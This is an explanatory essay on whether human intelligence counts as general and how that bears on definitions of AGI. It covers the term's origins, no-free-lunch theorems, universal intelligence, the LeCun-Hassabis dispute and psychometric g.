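# Is human intelligence general, and what that means for defining AGI

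## Five meanings of "general", and how the dispute over AGI began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Most definitions treat the human mind as the example of a general mind, but researchers disagree about whether it is general. Some hold that people can learn almost anything, given time. Others think people are good at what their ancestors needed to do and poor at nearly everything else, and that they don't notice this because they rarely come across the things they cannot do.

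In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general". The news site The Decoder reported both sides in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025).

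After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. Whether such claims are true depends partly on what "general" means, and the field has used the word in several senses.

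### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, on how molecular manufacturing and AI might set off arms races. Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human mind at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations". They could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain inside, and Gubrud expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

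Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the name again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of papers on powerful AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that Legg suggested the name in response to an email asking friends for a better title. "Strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred term, was a poor alternative because it implied that existing systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. In an interview, the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, Goertzel was less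 sure whether Legg or another AI researcher, Peter Voss, had proposed the name. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2006 or 2007 according to other writers.

The "general" in AGI came partly from psychology. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*. Goertzel considers the name's connection to *g* one of its strengths. Pei Wang, a contributor to the volume, goes further in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), crediting *g* with inspiring the concept of AGI itself.

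Goertzel also lists "general" among the name's weak points, because no real system will ever be totally general. He and Pennachin expressed the same reservation about people in the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis, but granted that human intelligence "is not all that general". Much of it, they wrote, serves situations that recurred in human evolution, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. They considered it general "in principle", but said that for many other problems people have to fall back on slow methods like mathematics and programming. Their paragraph contained both LeCun's view and something close to Hassabis's, some twenty years before the two men quarrelled. Wang and Goertzel had also already answered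 the outright denial. Their list of common doubts, in the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on AGI, includes "There is no such thing as general intelligence" in nearly those words.

Humans became the reference point anyway. Gubrud was writing about replacing human labour, so the human worker was the natural measure, and *g* came from testing people. Humans were also the only example to study. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the field as working from "a sample of one", and tries to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities "a key reference point" and say that a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities would be both a philosophical and a practical milestone. But not everyone in the founding circle gave the human level special standing. "The human level is an arbitrary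 point," Goertzel told George Musser of *Scientific American*, whose *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) traced the term's drift.

### Five meanings

Between them, AI researchers and psychologists use "general" in at least five senses. Wang lists four readings of the "G" in AGI. An AGI might be a system that can solve all problems, though Wang calls this reading naive and says no AGI researcher has ever proposed it. It might solve all the problems humans can solve, or all computable problems, or it might be able to *try* any problem it can represent. All four readings describe what a machine should achieve. Psychologists have used "general" for two other things, a pattern in many people's test scores and a kind of process inside one person's head.

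*Statistical generality* means that, across a population, people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In most schools, the pupils with the best marks in mathematics tend to have above-average marks in history and French. Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the *positive manifold*, and *g* is the factor that summarises it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how the pattern has turned up across many test batteries, populations and cultures.

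A *general mechanism* is a mental process that serves many kinds of task; psychologists also call it domain-general. For example, a shopper keeping a running total, a waiter remembering an order on the way to the kitchen and a driver remembering the next two turnings all hold a few items in mind for a short while. If the same kind of short-term store holds prices, dishes and directions, it is a general mechanism. Separate stores for numbers and places would each be closer to a *module*, a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem.

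Claims about versatility usually concern *breadth*, the range of tasks that an individual or system can already do well. A farmer who can repair a pump, help a cow to calve, file a tax return and talk a neighbour out of a lawsuit, all in one day, has considerable breadth. Breadth comes in degrees. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided AI systems into narrow and general ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split and proposed five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes both schemes.

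*Adaptability* is the range of new tasks that a person or system can learn, and how quickly they can learn them. Someone is adaptable if, within two years of moving abroad, they have learned the language, a different trade and how to drive on the other side of the road, whatever they could do on arrival. Writers on AGI often confuse breadth with adaptability, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote. The claim that the average educated adult can already plan, move about, reason abstractly and understand what they see is about breadth, while the claim that human beings can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing is about adaptability. The paper also sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system can do tasks "out of the box" or can learn to do them.

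The most demanding sense is *universality*, competence at, or the ability to learn, every computable task. A task is computable if some step-by-step procedure can complete it. A home computer, for example, can run a payroll, a chess program or a weather model, and only memory and time limit what else it could run. Hassabis was defending human generality in this sense when he wrote that a general system could in theory learn anything computable. Legg and the theorist Marcus Hutter had earlier used "universal intelligence" for the ability to act well in all computable environments, and Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing that with general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues read the exchange as distinguishing performing everywhere, which is universal intelligence, from being able to adapt to any computable task, which is what Hassabis meant by general intelligence. Universality, as defined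 here, includes both.

### How the meanings come apart

Imagine a town of a thousand people who are exact copies of one versatile woman. She cooks, mends engines, does algebra and picks up languages easily, so every inhabitant has great breadth and great adaptability. Now give the whole town a vocabulary test and a test with jigsaw puzzles. The correlation between two tests is

r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ · s_y),

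where cov(x, y) measures how far people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, and sₓ and s_y measure how widely the scores on each test spread. In this town nobody is above average on anything. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction are zero and *r* has no value. Lucky guesses would scatter real scores a little, but a lucky guess about a word does not make a lucky guess about a jigsaw piece more likely, so the correlations would hover around zero. The town has no *g*, because *g* needs differences between people. Its inhabitants are as capable as before.

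Psychologists have had this argument about real people. In 2004, Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that *g* is an evolved mechanism for processing information that all humans share. *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (Borsboom and Dolan, 2006) replied that the evidence for *g* concerns a source of differences between individuals and doesn't support a mechanism typical of the species. Kanazawa answered in 2010 that a universal trait can also vary, just as all humans walk on two legs but run at different speeds. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues rejected this argument in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*, including his inference that *g* can measure the shared adaptation. The analogy suggests why, since a stopwatch can rank runners but can't show how hips and knees make walking possible, and if everyone ran at the same pace, there would be no differences to rank.

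A group can also show a *g* factor without its members having broad abilities. Five-year-olds can do few things well by adult standards, but their test scores can still correlate. There is also evidence of a *g* factor in mice, whose range of abilities is narrow.

Psychologists disagree about whether *g* points to a general mechanism, and *General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) describes some of their positions. Arthur Jensen linked individual differences in *g* to how quickly and efficiently people process information, which would be a general mechanism or close to one. Supporters of the *mutualism* model treat *g* as a weighted sum of test scores that explains nothing by itself. They hold that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic textbook, and after some years the two skills are correlated even though no single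 process underlies both.

Breadth does not require a general mechanism either. A mind with enough specialized modules could handle many kinds of task even if each module handled only a few. Breadth and adaptability can also occur separately. A newborn baby can do almost nothing but can learn any human language, while an old craftsman may have many skills but be unlikely to learn another. A system can also be universal without yet being able to do much. A new computer with no software can in principle run any program, but it cannot do a particular job, such as payroll, until someone installs a program for it.

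### Generality and level of skill

Being general, in any of the five meanings, is different from being very good at something. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but does little besides arithmetic. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Pennachin and Goertzel reversed it, noting that people asked to pass for calculators would give themselves away by their delays. Musser describes calculators as "superhuman but narrow" and contrasts them with the first large language models (AI systems that learn from text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but general. A ten-year-old is also general without being an expert, and can read, fry an egg and play football, though not to a professional standard.

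Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turned the distinction into two measures: *capability*, which concerns how much an agent can do, and *generality*, which concerns how its successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. Suppose two students each solve fifty problems out of a hundred. One solves the fifty easiest, whatever their subject. The other solves every chemistry problem, including the hardest, but fails easy ones in every other subject. The first student is more general, because that student's performance is complete up to a certain level of difficulty. Neither measure depends on comparison with a population, so both would work for a single inhabitant of the town of copies, where *g* would not.

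People discussing AGI often merge the two dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, AI well beyond the human level. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen makes a similar complaint in a University of California article by Erika Johnson, adding that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. Burnell and colleagues keep the dimensions separate and require both, so in the DeepMind framework a system has to be highly capable and highly general.

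### Which evidence bears on which meaning

Researchers have looked for human generality using very different methods, which produce different kinds of evidence. Tables of correlations describe a population, while neurologists learn about the parts of a single mind from injuries that remove one ability and spare another. Breadth is hard to study by any method, because a count of the tasks someone can do depends on who chose the tasks.

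| Kind of evidence | What researchers examine | Meaning it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical arguments | What any finite learner could achieve over all possible problems | Universality; outer limits of adaptability |
| Test scores | Correlations between tests across many people | Statistical generality |
| Reasoning experiments | Whether people solve the same logical problem equally well in different settings | General mechanism |
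| Brain damage and brain imaging | Which abilities fail together, and which regions work on many tasks | General mechanism |
| Training studies | Whether practice on one task improves performance on others | Adaptability; general mechanism |
| Comparison with other animals | What different species can do and learn; correlations within a species | Breadth; adaptability; statistical generality |
| Statistical studies of AI systems | Scores of many systems on many benchmarks | Statistical generality among systems; breadth of each system |

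## Mathematical arguments about the limits of any finite mind

The broadest argument against general intelligence comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*. The physicist David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s, and in 1997 he and William Macready published a version for search problems. Roughly, if you average over every possible problem, no method of learning or searching does better than any other, including guessing. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that people often cite the theorems to argue that a general-purpose algorithm cannot exist. If that were right, it would apply to brains as well as computers.

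### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about search. Suppose a surveyor wants to find the lowest point of a landscape in thick fog and can measure only one spot at a time. A sensible method is to keep heading downhill. Now imagine every landscape that could exist, including those where the height of each spot has nothing to do with the height of its neighbours, and count each landscape once. For any two search methods *a* and *b*,

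Σ_f Φ(a, f, m) = Σ_f Φ(b, f, m),

where *f* runs over all the landscapes, *m* is the number of different spots measured so far, and Φ is any score based on the heights found. The downhill method therefore does no better overall than a method that always heads uphill, a comparison that comes from Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. Whatever it gains on some landscapes it loses on others.

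The counterpart for supervised learning, where a learner sees some examples with the right answers and has to predict the rest, can be checked by hand in a small case. Suppose a wild fruit comes in four sizes, each of which is either safe (0) or poisonous (1). There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, from 0000 (all safe) to 1111 (all poisonous). A learner is told about the three smallest sizes and has to guess the largest. If the first three are all safe, only the rules 0000 and 0001 remain, and they disagree about the largest fruit. Any other set of three labels also leaves two rules, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. A learner who expects the last label to repeat the one before it is right under eight of the 16 rules, and so is a learner who expects it to change. The same is true of every other possible learner, so each one averages 50% across the 16 rules.

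*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) works through a similar case, in which someone guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method gets one history entirely right and one entirely wrong, makes one mistake in three histories, and makes two mistakes in the other three.

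### What changes when simple rules are more likely

These results depend on counting all the possibilities equally. Suppose instead that simple rules are more common in nature than complicated ones. One rough measure of a rule's complexity is how often the label changes as the fruit gets bigger. Let each change halve a rule's weight:

| Changes | Rules | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
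| 0 | 0000, 1111 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 0001, 0011, 0111, 1000, 1100, 1110 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 0010, 0100, 0110, 1001, 1011, 1101 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 0101, 1010 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the first three labels are, the rule that repeats the third label now has twice the weight of the rule that switches. The learner who expects repetition is right two thirds of the time (36 out of a total weight of 54), and the contrarian one third. A preference for simplicity does better here because simple rules are more likely in this imaginary world.

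Critics of the theorems think equal weighting was never reasonable. Lattimore and Hutter point out that after a thousand years of blue skies, equal weighting makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who described equal weighting as the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well there.

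Wolpert replies that he never recommended equal weights and uses them only in proofs. His main point is that a method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is actually used on. Showing that the world is uneven does not show which method suits it. If complicated fruit were more common and the weights in the table were reversed, the contrarian would be right two thirds of the time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert also needs to justify averaging over possible worlds in the first place, and has not done so.

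Whether people are general depends less on this dispute than on what the world is like. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible, meaning that a short description can reproduce them, whereas almost no dataset drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much. The paper also found that neural networks are biased toward simple functions. Even convolutional networks, which were designed for images, had a simplicity bias that suited tabular data. The Poggio Lab at MIT attributes the world's learnability to "sparse compositionality", which roughly means that the functions worth learning are built from simpler functions with few inputs each. If that is right, a learner with one well-chosen bias could do well on many different real tasks.

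A bias towards simplicity doesn't guarantee success, though. Lattimore and Hutter prove that it beats chance when simple problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak". They also give an example in which this bias fails. Sixteen items are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and each item's correct label is its first digit. A learner who sees only the first eight items, all labelled zero, concludes that every label is zero and gets the other eight wrong.

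Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a more modest version of the theorem that does not depend on weights. For any method that goes from data to conclusions by a fixed rule, there is some situation where it does badly and another such method does well, so no such method is universal. They add that the theorems do not cover methods that also take in assumptions about the specific problem, or reasoning with an irreducibly informal element, which may include everyday human reasoning. But if a brain's whole development and learning amount to one very complicated fixed rule, the limit applies to people too, and there are learnable worlds in which they would fail.

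### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built the preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chess programs alike, and took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

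π is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and acts. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is finite. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), just as every change of label halved the weight of a rule about fruit. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

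The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward it too. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

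Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) would require checking every program shorter than the best one found so far, and no general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop. Υ is also a sum over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the answer without ever being sure of reaching it.

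The score also depends on the *reference machine*, the computer whose programs determine what counts as short. In the fruit example, the weights depend in the same way on how the fruit is ordered. Under the rule 0011, the two smaller sizes are safe and the two larger ones are poisonous, so the label changes once. If sorting the fruit by colour instead swaps the middle two sizes, the same rule becomes 0101, with three changes, and its weight falls from 4 to 1. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to any complexity, and that the constant is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Lattimore and Hutter also concede that the choice of machine can matter a good deal for short strings, and the simplest environments, which carry the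 most weight, are the ones with short descriptions.

The formula can't settle how general people are, because nobody can compute a person's score and the ranking of two agents can depend on the choice of machine. It does clarify that "universal intelligence" is a matter of degree, since Υ has no passing score. A person could fall far short of the maximum and still score much higher than a chess computer. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, very low on the scale, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

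### The case that people are specialised

Well before his quarrel with Hassabis, LeCun objected to the term AGI in an AI Podcast interview, *Yann LeCun*, because he considered human intelligence "very, very specialized". He later called the term a misnomer at a Paris conference in February 2025, in a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part. His 2026 paper with Goldfeder, Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv makes the case at greater length, using the no-free-lunch theorem mainly against definitions of AGI that cover all computable tasks and other arguments to support its claims about people.

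Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that people who call humans general are reasoning in a circle, because they define generality by what humans can do and then present humanity as the best example of it. Anyone who reasons this way is mistaken, since the same argument would make frogs general by the standard of what frogs can do. But refuting this argument for human generality does not show that people are narrow. The charge also does not apply to Hassabis, whose standard is the set of computable tasks and does not mention humans.

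Their own position has a similar weakness. They grant that people have "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize", but only within the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. If that range includes whatever people turn out to be able to learn, no evidence could count against the claim. If it excludes skills that humans didn't evolve to have, such as doing organic chemistry or flying helicopters, then people can adapt well beyond it.

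A second argument is that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. On the AI Podcast, LeCun compared this to the physics of gases. A physicist can measure the pressure and temperature of a gas, but has to lump nearly all the motion of its molecules together as heat. He suggested that this motion may have strong structure that people are "not wired to perceive". This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general, because people would have that feeling whether or not they were general. But it doesn't show how large the blind spots are. People have also discovered quite a few things they can't perceive, such as radio waves and ultrasound, and built instruments to detect them.

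LeCun has tried to quantify the blind spots. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, each eye sends the brain about a million bits at a time. Recognising a pattern, such as a face, means answering yes or no for every possible input. With *n* bits there are 2^n inputs and 2^(2^n) possible rules for assigning a yes or no to each. Two bits give four inputs and 16 rules, as with the fruit. Ten bits already give about 10^308 rules, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a million bits give 2^(2^1,000,000). LeCun said the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these.

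The arithmetic is right, and Goldfeder and colleagues also write that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. But the same limit applies to every machine. A system with *B* bits of adjustable memory has at most 2^B settings, so it can represent at most 2^B functions. Representing all the functions in the argument would take 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than any memory that fits in the universe could hold. By this standard, a computer the size of a planet would also be ridiculously specialised. Almost all the missing functions are also patternless lists of answers. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, so most of these functions have no description much shorter than the list. Nobody could state such a task, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to do it.

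Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to *Moravec's paradox*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some that are hard for people, such as chess, are easier for computers. They conclude that the tasks people find natural are those that mattered for survival, whether or not they are simple. LeCun made the same point on the podcast that The Decoder reported, saying that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. The paradox is good evidence that people are bad judges of how difficult a task is, and it suggests that evolution equipped them especially well for seeing and moving. But those claims are about which tasks are easy, and with effort people also learn chess and calculus, which a mind confined to its ancestral tasks could not learn at all.

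Goldfeder and colleagues' best-known example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he isn't good at chess, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better, and that we call him good only because we compare him with other people. LeCun says people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the many possible sequences of moves.

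This argument is mostly about level of skill, though, rather than range. Legg and Hutter use chess to make the opposite point, noting that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that they claim only that people cannot adapt to such tasks "at a high level", but whether that is true depends on where the level is set. Millions of people have learned to play a decent club game, but if the standard is the best possible machine, people can't adapt to chess, and they probably can't adapt to long division either.

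### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis complained, with Elon Musk's endorsement, that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. In the post that The Decoder quotes, Hassabis accepts that in practice any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he argues that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He describes human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines".

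A Turing machine is an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, by following a table of rules. Some Turing machines are *universal*: with the right program on the tape, they can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can. People can do this too, if they have a pencil, unlimited paper and the patience to follow the rules without mistakes.

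Turing-completeness is a real ability, but a very common one. An ordinary laptop has it, apart from the limit on its memory. So does the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Nobody would call the Game of Life a general mind. If Turing-completeness were enough for general intelligence, the first programmable computers would have counted as AGI.

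Hassabis also wrote about *learning* anything computable, which is much harder than running a program that somebody else supplies. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* includes a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any program *p* that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the earlier bits. This sequence is computable, because anyone who can run *p* can produce it, yet *p* gets every bit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. A different program that contains a copy of *p* can predict the same sequence perfectly.

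One predictor escapes this trap, in a sense. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses calling a predictor "universally reliable" if it eventually converges on the right predictions for all computable patterns. The theorist Ray Solomonoff devised a method that meets this standard by combining all computable hypotheses and giving more weight to the simpler ones. But as Lattimore and Hutter note, the weights are incomputable, so no computer can run the method exactly. If brains are approximate Turing machines, as Hassabis holds, they can't run it exactly either.

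Read literally, then, his claim is false, because no single brain or AI system could learn every computable task from data alone. A weaker reading is that for every computable task, some set of instructions would enable a person to carry it out. That is true in principle, but someone else may have to find the instructions first.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not use this proof. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and add that it would make little difference if they were, because with finite time, memory and attention people can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". Someone who performed one step of a calculation every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a laptop does in about a second. Most of what a person could compute in theory would therefore take longer than a human life. But every physical system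 has limited time and memory, including the adaptable AI systems that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, so these limits alone can't show that people are unusually narrow.

### How much of each claim survives

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Nobody in the exchange has shown that people are universal, and on the strict definition they can't be. The remaining dispute is about adaptability, meaning how many of the problems with enough structure for some learner to master could also be mastered by a person.

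Hassabis's best evidence on that point is that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, have produced chess, science and the Boeing 747. Chess is the weakest of these examples, since people designed the game to suit themselves. The 747 is more convincing, because the way air flows over a wing doesn't depend on what people find natural. But no individual could design and build a 747 from nothing. Thousands of people did it, using several centuries of other people's mathematics, so the example is better evidence of what humanity can learn than of what one brain can.

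LeCun's best evidence is a thought experiment from the AI Podcast, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information from the eye still arrives, but points that are neighbours in the world end up far apart in the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours. Nobody has tried it, but if he is right, it reveals a more interesting limit than his count of functions does, because a suitable learner could solve this problem. Specifying one scrambling of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, which is no more than the eye sends in 19 glances. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points from how often they are active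 at the same time.

An engineer with a recording of the scrambled signals could write that program. People would then have used mathematics to solve a problem that their visual system could not. Pennachin and Goertzel had this slow route in mind when they called human intelligence general "in principle". Whether this counts as human adaptability depends on whether the computer counts as part of the person's abilities or as a replacement for a missing one.

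## Test scores and what their correlations show

For more than a century, psychologists have given the same people different cognitive tests and nearly always found that those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. This pattern is called the positive manifold. Hardly anyone disputes that it exists, but researchers disagree about its cause. At least four explanations predict much the same correlations, and only one of them includes a single general ability.

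### Spearman's schoolchildren

Charles Spearman started from a few small groups, mostly of schoolchildren. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he compared how well pupils did at school with how finely they could distinguish musical notes, shades and weights. At a preparatory school for boys, he found these correlations:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
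|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling pitches apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Boys who were good at classics even tended to be good at telling two nearly identical notes apart. Each activity other than classics has its highest correlation with classics and its lowest with pitch or music.

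Spearman's explanation was that all six activities depend, to different degrees, on something they have in common. In modern notation, λᵢ is how strongly activity *i* depends on the common factor, which psychologists call its *loading*. If everything else that affects a score is peculiar to that activity, then

rᵢⱼ = λᵢ · λⱼ.

An activity with a high loading, such as classics, therefore correlates strongly with all the others.

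Spearman also realised that inaccurate measurement makes correlations look weaker than they are. In a village school, ratings of intelligence correlated at only 0.38 with tests of the senses. But the ratings correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average, and the three sensory tests at 0.25, so all these measures were noisy. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) corrects for the noise and gives a correlation of about 1. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, as it should have.

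Spearman concluded that the common element in intelligence was the same as the common element in the senses. His chief correlation came from only 22 boys, all taking music lessons, and he admitted that his law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis". He also left open whether the cause was one function or several, calling it "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Most later theories differ on that question.

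### How g is calculated

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, covering vocabulary, arithmetic, jigsaw puzzles and memory for digits, and every pair of tests has a moderate correlation of 0.4. Someone who scores higher than 98% of the group on vocabulary will, on average, score higher than about 79% on arithmetic.

To find *g*, a psychologist first rescales the tests so that each has a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread.) The total variance is then 4. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible, when the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is

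¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.4) = 2.2,

where the 4 comes from the tests themselves and the 12 from the pairs, counted in both directions. This is the same as 1 + 3 × 0.4. The first component's share of the total is therefore

(1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 = 55%.

That figure overstates *g*, because the first component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Even if the four tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 25% of the variance. *Factor analysis* separates the shared variance from the rest. Each test then has a loading of √0.4, or about 0.63, and *g* accounts for the square of that, or 40% of the variance. The difference shrinks as the number of tests grows. With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.4, the first component accounts for 45%.

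Researchers often ignore this difference. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) cites a survey of published work in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses treated the first component as *g*. The paper also found that small sets of tests estimate *g* too poorly for theoretical research.

### Evidence from other tests and other countries

In 1993, the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets on human abilities. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) credit this reanalysis with making the existence of *g* widely accepted, and say in *The evolution of general intelligence* that *g* usually explains around 40% of the variance.

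The pattern also appears outside rich countries. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, collected 97 samples from non-industrialised countries, totalling 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the samples. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged, but they correlated and shared one higher factor. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average, about the same as in Western samples.

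The *g* factor also depends little on which tests people take, as long as the tests are varied. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three sets of tests to the same people and found that the *g* factors from the three sets correlated perfectly. They repeated this with five sets and 500 Dutch seamen in *Still just 1 g* (2008). The *g* factors correlated at 0.95 or higher, except with the one from a set of just four similar kinds of pattern puzzle, where the lowest correlation was 0.77.

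### CHC theory

The most popular description of how abilities fit together is the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll model*, or CHC theory, named after Carroll and two other psychologists, Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has three layers, with *g* at the top, *broad abilities* in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include *fluid intelligence*, which is the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge, and *crystallised intelligence*, which is the ability to use what one has learned. Others include short-term memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability. An example of a narrow ability is induction, a part of fluid intelligence that people use to work out which shape completes a pattern.

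The middle layer exists because some tests correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict. For example, two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a jigsaw puzzle. Spearman had already noticed this with Latin and French. After he corrected for noise, what the two Latin papers shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the two French papers shared, so each language also involved something specific to it.

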